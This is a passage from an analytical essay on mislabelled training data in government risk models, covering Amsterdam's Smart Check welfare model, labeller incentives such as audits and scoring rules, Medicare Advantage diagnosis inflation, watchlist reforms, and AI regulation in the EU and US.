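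The NSA probably labeled its seven known couriers correctly. But confirmed terrorists are a poor substitute for a random sample, because a model trained on people the agency has already caught may miss those who behave differently.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried one of these corrections on real applicants. In 2019, the city began designing Smart Check, a model to select welfare applications for investigation. The city wanted fewer investigations, a higher share of them justified, and no bias against vulnerable groups. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes the project, and Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* analyses its results.

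The training data came from 3,400 past investigations. More than half had the label "investigation worthy", though the city's caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. The city admitted that the labelling was subjective. A city adviser said that more than half of the city's investigations of applications found no wrongdoing. If that figure covers similar cases, some of the "investigation worthy" labels must have meant only that an investigation seemed reasonable.

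The model used 15 features, such as assets and previous benefits, and left out nationality and gender. When the city first tested it on past applications, people without Dutch citizenship were 30% more likely than Dutch citizens to be wrongly flagged, and people with a non-Western nationality were nearly twice as likely as those with a Western one. The caseworkers, by contrast, wrongly flagged Dutch people and women more often.

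The city then reweighted the training data to equalise the share of each group that the model wrongly flagged. It gave less weight to non-Western applicants with a positive label and more to those with a negative one, and did the reverse for Western applicants. This worked on the test data, and the model also seemed 20% more accurate than the caseworkers.

The original model's results already contained a warning, because in one breakdown by citizenship two measures of error pointed in opposite directions. The model wrongly flagged 18% of non-Dutch applicants and 14% of Dutch ones, but among the people it flagged, the flag was wrong for 40% of the Dutch and 33% of the non-Dutch. Both can be true because, as the published figures imply, about 60% of the non-Dutch applicants had a positive label, compared with 47% of the Dutch. This gap might reflect real differences or biased labelling. Reweighting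 narrowed the first disparity and widened the second, and the city had no trusted sample to show which disparity was closer to the truth.

In mid-2023, the city ran a pilot on nearly 1,600 new applications. The model flagged more people than the city had wanted and was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved an investigation. The bias had also changed direction. The model was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones.

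The model probably flagged too many people because it had learned from data in which about half of the cases were positive. It flagged anyone with a score above 0.56, but if only 7% of real applicants deserved an investigation, an applicant with that score would have roughly a 9% chance of deserving one. Lighthouse Reports also concludes that the cut-off was too low and says that the city could easily have raised it.

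Nobody has established why the bias reversed. Chance may have played a part. If 800 men and 800 women had applied, and the model had wrongly flagged 80 of the men and 98 of the women, a gap that large would occur about 15% of the time even if the model treated men and women alike. The city had also tuned the weights to one set of cases, and new applicants may have differed from them. City employees decided whether each flag was justified, so any bias in their judgement would also affect the results.

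The pilot can't settle this. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, so there was no comparison group. Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the official Dutch entry on the model, says staff could still refer an application the model had not flagged. But unless they checked a random sample of those applications, the city couldn't reliably estimate how many cases the model missed.

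The project's manager wanted about another year of testing, but the alderman responsible, Rutger Groot Wassink, stopped the pilot in November 2023, after the city had spent roughly €500,000. He later said he would have found it hard to justify a pilot that showed "enormous bias". The experiment shows that equal error rates on old data are weak evidence about new applicants, and that the city was right to test the model again before relying on it. It doesn't prove that reweighting can't work.

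Rotterdam had used a welfare fraud model since 2018, according to van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes (2025), and told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether the model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups. Journalists later found bias against women, parents and people who were not native Dutch speakers, and the city suspended the system.

### Choosing another label or no model

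A developer who can't correct a label may be able to replace it. Li and colleagues distinguish labels that measure the wrong thing from labels that people apply unfairly, and more careful labelling won't help with the first kind. Amsterdam could have trained a model to predict whether a full investigation would find that someone was being overpaid, which is more specific than "investigation worthy". But the city would have had to investigate some applicants at random, because otherwise the new label would exist only for people caseworkers had already suspected.

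The other option is to build no model. Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model* reports that Sweden's social insurance agency stopped using its benefit fraud model after the data protection authority intervened. In Amsterdam, stopping meant going back to caseworkers who were biased against women and Dutch people, according to the city's own analysis. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, objected that stopping was also a decision, one that left a biased process in place.

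Berkers has a point, but a model isn't the only way to improve on the caseworkers. The city could give them clearer criteria and check a random share of their decisions. A biased model can also do more harm than a biased caseworker, because it applies the same mistake to every application. Not building a model seems better when nobody can get a trusted sample, because the agency couldn't tell whether its corrections had worked. Agencies usually have this problem with terrorism, and much less often with welfare fraud.

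An agency can also use a model to find people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised Amsterdam, asked why the city didn't build one, Pulitzer Center reports. The labels would still have gaps, because old case files contain few people who never applied. But the city could check each prediction by inviting the person to apply, and most mistakes would result in an unnecessary letter instead of a home visit.

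## Changing the incentives and checks on those who label

An agency could also try to get better labels in the first place. The customs officer's 1% cut-off came from a penalty of 99 units for a miss and one for a false flag. It would rise if the agency blamed officers less for honest misses or penalized them more for false flags.

### Penalties for false flags

Suppose an outsider audits a random share *a* of the officer's flags, and the officer pays a penalty K for each one that proves false. A false flag then costs F + aK on average, and the cut-off becomes

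p > (F + aK) / (F + aK + M).

The right cut-off is 10% once the harm to innocent travellers is counted. For the officer to use that cut-off, aK, the share of flags audited times the penalty, must equal that harm, which is 10 units. If the outsider audits 5% of flags, K must be 200 units, twice the officer's penalty for missing a smuggler. If the outsider audits half of them, 20 units is enough. Officers would probably resist the larger penalty, so frequent audits with small penalties look more realistic.

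Takáts suggests charging banks a fee for every suspicious activity report. This is cheaper than auditing because it needs no auditor, but it also makes true reports more expensive. Where officers have an arrest target, the agency can start by dropping it, because a reward of 10 units per flag would cancel nearly all of the audit penalty and bring the cut-off back to about 1%.

Agencies object that officers who fear a penalty for false flags will miss more real cases, and they are right that misses would rise. With a cut-off of 10%, the officer would let through all 1,000 of the earlier travellers who each had a 5% chance of smuggling, about 50 of whom would be smugglers. If a miss harms the public enough to justify a 1% cut-off, the penalty makes things worse.

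But the objection applies to penalties for *searching* people, and a developer only needs accurate labels. The agency could let officers open any suitcase they like, and have them record the reason for the search separately from what they found. Only the record of what they found would serve as a label, and officers would be penalized only if that record was false. This doesn't work for watchlists, because a search rarely settles whether someone belongs on the list. An auditor can usually establish only whether the file supports the nomination. A penalty for unsupported nominations would discourage careless ones, but it would also encourage agents to write more persuasive files.

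### Paying for honest probabilities

An officer who can write only "smuggler" or "innocent" cannot record any doubt. Under a *scoring rule*, the officer states a probability instead and is rewarded or penalized according to what turns out to be true. In the best-known scoring rule, the Brier score, the penalty is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a smuggler and 0 for anyone else.

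Suppose the charge is $1,000 times that square, and the officer believes that a traveller has a 5% chance of smuggling. The average charge is $47.50 if the officer states 5%, $70 if they state 20%, and $950 if they state 100%. For any actual belief p and stated probability q, misstating adds $1,000 × (q − p)² to the average charge, so the officer always pays least on average by stating what they believe.

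But the extra cost of a modest exaggeration is small. An officer who worries about an inquiry might gladly pay $22.50 to have "20%" on file instead of "5%". The rule also works only if someone finds out the truth. If auditors check only one traveller in twenty, the agency can keep the average incentive the same by multiplying the charge by twenty and applying it only to those travellers. But for someone suspected of planning an attack, there may never be an outcome to compare with the officer's figure.

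### Paying labellers who agree

*Peer prediction*, which Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser introduced in 2005, tries to assess labellers without knowing the correct labels, by comparing their answers with each other. Paying labellers simply for agreeing would fail, because two officers who flag nobody always agree. To avoid this problem, Dasgupta and Ghosh proposed in 2013 to pay two labellers when they agree on the same case, and to subtract a payment when one labeller's answer on one case matches the other's answer on a different case.

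Suppose both payments are $1, and two officers have the error rates from the customs file, where 4% of travellers smuggle. Students make up 10% of travellers.

| What both officers do | Agree on the same traveller | Match on different travellers | Average pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge each traveller independently | 89.6% | 85.3% | 4.3 cents |
| Flag everyone | 100% | 100% | 0 cents |
| Flag every student | 100% | 82% | 18 cents |

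Careful work pays more than flagging everyone, as intended. But flagging every student pays four times as much as careful work, even if no student has ever smuggled anything. Officers could flag the same people without conspiring, because they attended the same training course or because two agencies read the same informant's report. The payment rewards any information the labellers have in common, whether or not it concerns smuggling.

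Spot checks by a trusted outsider can help, but adding peer prediction to them may not be worthwhile. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown found in 2016 that when labellers can coordinate on a shared cue that takes little effort to observe, schemes that combine peer prediction with spot checks need more checks than a scheme that pays a flat rate and relies on the checks alone. Peer prediction seems best suited to large groups of strangers with no stake in the answer, whereas the labellers here are a few agencies that fear the same mistake.

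### Medicare Advantage

The best measurements of how pay affects labels come from American health insurance. Medicare, the public programme for people over 65, lets them choose a private insurer through Medicare Advantage. The government pays the insurer a fixed sum per member, averaging $16,242 in 2026, and pays more for members with more recorded diagnoses. In traditional Medicare, the government mostly pays doctors for each service, so they have less reason to record every condition. Researchers can therefore compare the diagnoses of similar people under the two arrangements. They cannot make this comparison for watchlists, because no agency without a stake in the outcome labels the same people.

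The government will spend $76 billion more on Medicare Advantage members in 2026 than it would if they were in traditional Medicare, a difference of 14%, according to MedPAC's *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026). MedPAC is the commission that advises Congress on Medicare. It would be a mistake to blame the whole sum on exaggerated diagnoses. MedPAC attributes $57 billion to insurers attracting people who are cheaper to treat than their diagnoses suggest, and $22 billion to the recording of more diagnoses. (The two add up to slightly more than the total because spending would otherwise have been about $3 billion lower.)

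Some of the additional diagnoses are real. A doctor in traditional Medicare may treat a patient's heart and never record the mild diabetes, while an insurer has a reason to get it recorded. Recording real diabetes lowers the miss rate and inventing it raises the false-label rate, but the insurer earns the same either way. MedPAC says the data often don't show which diagnoses are real.

Insurers dispute the estimate. Buck (2026), in *MedPAC*, a memo for the industry group Better Medicare Alliance, cites an analysis by leaders of CMS, the agency that runs Medicare. That analysis puts the difference in recording at only 1.5–2%. MedPAC estimates about 4% after the government's standard deduction and 10% before it. Even a 1.5% difference would be worth billions of dollars a year.

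That standard deduction is the simplest of the government's remedies. The law requires CMS to reduce all insurers' risk scores by at least 5.9%, and CMS has never deducted more. The deduction corrects the average score but doesn't reward accuracy. An insurer that records diagnoses exactly as traditional Medicare would receives $94.10 for every $100 of expected cost. One that inflates its scores by 20% receives $112.90, and each new diagnosis still brings in more money. MedPAC found eight organisations whose 2024 scores were more than 20% above those in traditional Medicare. It also found that 16% of members belonged to plans that lost more from the deduction than they had gained from extra diagnoses. A developer who subtracted the same α from every police district would make a similar mistake.

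A new formula called V28, which CMS phased in between 2024 and 2026, goes further by changing which diagnoses earn money. For example, it dropped angina. MedPAC estimates that V28 reduced the gap in scores by 2.9 percentage points in each of the three years. Georgetown CHIR's *The Game(ing) isn’t Over* notes that after the first year's data came in, MedPAC cut its estimate of the 2025 gap from 16.4% to 12.5%.

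This is good evidence that the government can limit what inflated labels cost, but weaker evidence that insurers became more accurate. An insurer that recorded the same diagnoses as before would have a lower score under V28, because V28 no longer counts some of them. According to the trade publication HMP Global Learning Network, several of MedPAC's commissioners called V28 a blunt tool that hurts careful insurers along with aggressive ones. One commissioner, Scott Sarran, said the payment system creates "irresistible incentives to play the game".

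### Why audits need extrapolation

CMS auditors also sample an insurer's members, request the medical records behind each paid diagnosis, and take back the money for any diagnosis the records don't support. How much this deters insurers depends on how CMS treats payments for members outside the sample.

Suppose an insurer has 50,000 members under one contract, and a tenth of them have an unsupported diagnosis worth $3,000, so the insurer gains $15 million. Auditors check 200 members and find 20 unsupported diagnoses. If the insurer repays only those, it loses $60,000 and keeps 99.6% of the gain. The penalty for each one found would have to be $750,000 to remove the profit. CMS can instead *extrapolate*, which means applying the sample's 10% error rate to the whole contract and demanding all $15 million. Even this only takes back the gain, so an insurer that expects to avoid some audits still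 profits.

A 2023 rule would have let CMS extrapolate for payments from 2018 onwards. A federal judge in Texas struck it down in September 2025 because CMS had not properly notified insurers of its reasons for changing how it would calculate the sums. CMS can still audit, but unless a higher court or a new rule restores extrapolation, the audits will look more like the $60,000 case.

There is little sign that audits made recording more accurate. By 2024, CMS had been auditing for well over a decade, but insurers' members still had risk scores 14% higher than similar people in traditional Medicare. The small repayments may explain this. Lawsuits can carry much larger penalties, and HMP Global Learning Network reports a recent $556 million settlement with Kaiser Permanente. But a settlement doesn't establish how many diagnoses were false or whether other insurers changed their behaviour.

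### Expiry, appeals and separate reviewers

Agencies rarely pay for security records one by one, so most proposals for these records rely on rules instead of prices.

An *expiry date* removes an entry from a list unless someone renews it. The 2009 audit of the terrorist watchlist found people who stayed listed long after their cases closed, often because an agent had not sent a form. With an expiry date, the same oversight would lead to their removal. Federal rules already require agencies to confirm or delete many shared criminal intelligence records after five years. But an agency might renew an entry because of encounters that the listing itself caused, such as airport stops, so renewal should require new evidence of wrongdoing. Developers also need to know why an entry disappeared, because an expired label means "unknown" and a training program that treats it as zero would mislabel some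 real threats as innocent.

*Notice and appeal* let the person who knows most about a false entry contest it. Since 2017, police in California have generally had to notify adults as well as children before adding them to a shared gang database, and people can challenge the decision in court. Giving notice is harder in terrorism cases, because a warning might help a real suspect. In some national security cases, Britain appoints security-cleared lawyers who see the secret evidence and argue for the person without revealing it.

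*Separating nominators from reviewers*, as the terrorist watchlist process already does, helps only if the reviewers face different consequences or look for evidence that the nominator didn't supply. A reviewer who would be named in an inquiry for rejecting a future bomber, and who risks nothing by accepting an innocent person, will accept evidence as weak as the nominator would. An agency could test its reviewers by adding fictitious nominations to the queue, each with too little evidence to justify acceptance. If reviewers accepted 60% of those, their approval of a real nomination would be weak evidence that it was justified. The test files would have to stay out of the live database.

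The reported results of gang database reforms are mostly counts of people listed or removed. CalGang shrank from more than 150,000 people in 2016 to roughly 78,000 by 2020, after California tightened its rules and put the attorney general in charge. In London, the police had removed more than 1,000 people from the Gangs Violence Matrix by early 2021 because they seemed to pose little or no risk of violence. The London figure is more informative because somebody had reassessed the people removed. California's total could have fallen because expired entries were deleted, weak ones were rejected, or officers stopped bothering to add anyone. The state auditor would have to repeat the 2016 check of entries against files to find out whether precision improved.

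### A bill to audit Homeland Security's nominations

In August 2025, Representative Bennie Thompson introduced the *Terrorist Watchlist Data Accuracy and Transparency Act* (2025) in the US Congress. It would make the Department of Homeland Security check each watchlist nomination for errors before sending it on, review all its nominations of citizens and permanent residents every year, and run random audits every month. If a review found an error or a person who no longer met the criteria, the department would have 24 hours to tell the FBI's screening centre and the National Counterterrorism Center.

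The bill would make reviews of this kind compulsory. The government's guidance already advises them, according to a fact sheet from the House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, who also argue that mistakes have become more likely since the government began to designate international criminal organisations as terrorist groups.

The bill is weak as an audit with incentives, because the department would audit itself and a false nomination would carry no penalty, so K is zero. The bill also doesn't cover the FBI's nominations. It requires an annual report to Congress, but only on how many people the department referred for "corrections or retractions" and how many nominations it recalled or reissued as a result. The report would not have to include the number of nominations reviewed, so Congress couldn't calculate an error rate. It could also count a misspelt name the same as a person who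 should never have been listed. Reporting the number reviewed and separating the two kinds of error would take almost no extra work.

The bill had not advanced since its introduction when Congress.wiki's *Terrorist Watchlist Data Accuracy and Transparency Act* recorded its status in May 2026.

### The privacy oversight board

Several of these checks need an auditor with no stake in the result. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board came close to being one for classified records until the president dismissed its Democratic members. It now has one member, two short of a quorum.

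Two of the dismissed members, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, sued, and a district judge ruled in May 2025 that their removal was illegal, according to Nextgov's *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body* (2025). In July, the D.C. Circuit (2025), the appeals court in Washington, suspended that ruling. It then put the case on hold until the Supreme Court decided a similar case about the Federal Trade Commission, as Bloomberg Law's *Appeal of Trump’s Privacy-Board Firings Put on Hold by D.C. Cir* (2025) reports.

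The Supreme Court sided with the president in June 2026, and presidents may now dismiss the heads of most independent regulatory agencies at will (DLA Piper, *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey’s Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence*, 2026). The privacy board's case was apparently still open in mid-November, when James (2026), in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*, urged the appeals court to protect the board. If LeBlanc and Felten lose, members of any future board will know that they could lose their jobs over a report the president dislikes. GAO is less exposed, because it works for Congress and the president can't dismiss its head.

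The board's staff still publish reports, under rules that apply when it has no quorum. In an April 2026 report on Section 702, they raised the agencies' objection about missed threats. Section 702 lets agencies collect foreigners' communications without a warrant, and the FBI can search the results for information about Americans. After a public scandal over improper searches and new restrictions from Congress, these searches fell from more than 57,000 in 2023 to 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025. The staff warned that failing to search where appropriate "could lead to a failure to identify threats", as Nextgov reports. They may be right, but the drop in searches can't show that threats were missed. The FBI would have to estimate what the roughly 50,000 searches it no longer ran would have found, for instance by checking how often earlier searches had turned up anything useful.

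### The EU's AI Act

European law regulates the models as well as the records. Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned systems that predict, solely from profiling or personality traits, whether a person will commit a crime. Police may still use AI to support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts linked to the crime.

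The ban leaves out many of the systems described in earlier sections. Forecasts of where crime will happen generally fall outside it, as do tools that flag suspicious company transactions or predict where smugglers hide drugs. The Act also exempts systems used only for national security or defence, which would cover most terrorist watchlists. The ban restricts what a prediction may be based on but doesn't require the training labels to be true. A detective who already had solid evidence could lawfully use a model trained on thousands of false arrests to help assess a suspect.

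A separate set of duties applies to labels in "high-risk" systems, which include many police risk scores and tools that decide who gets welfare. Developers must document where their data came from, state what they assume the data measure, and look for biases that could lead to discrimination. The data must be representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. The duty to state what the data are assumed to measure may be the most useful, because a developer would have to write down that they are using arrests as a proxy for offences.

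But Ceccon and colleagues point out that the rules don't define how to look for bias, and their experiments suggest the usual emphasis on representative data is misplaced. Besides flipping a disadvantaged group's labels, they tried removing its members from the training data. They then tested the models on unaltered data. Wrong labels tended to do more damage than missing people, especially when other features revealed who belonged to the group. The customs file would be perfectly representative if it included every traveller who passed through the airport, even with six in ten of its recorded smugglers innocent.

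The high-risk duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as policing and welfare. The original Act gave public authorities that already used such systems until August 2030 to comply.

### How US agencies classify their tools

The United States has no comparable federal statute. In a 2025 memorandum, the White House budget office told agencies to apply stricter safeguards to "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or similarly serious effects. Agencies must test these systems before use, assess their effects and data quality, monitor them, and train their operators. The memorandum doesn't cover national security systems.

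Each agency decides for itself whether a tool is high-impact, and the answer depends largely on how it interprets the phrase "principal basis". ICE can argue that its tip-processing system only summarises and sorts tips, since an analyst reads each one before anyone acts. By the same reasoning, a model that scored travellers for the customs agency might escape the safeguards as long as an officer made the final decision, even if officers nearly always followed the score. An agency with a stake in the labels would then also decide whether anyone had to check them.
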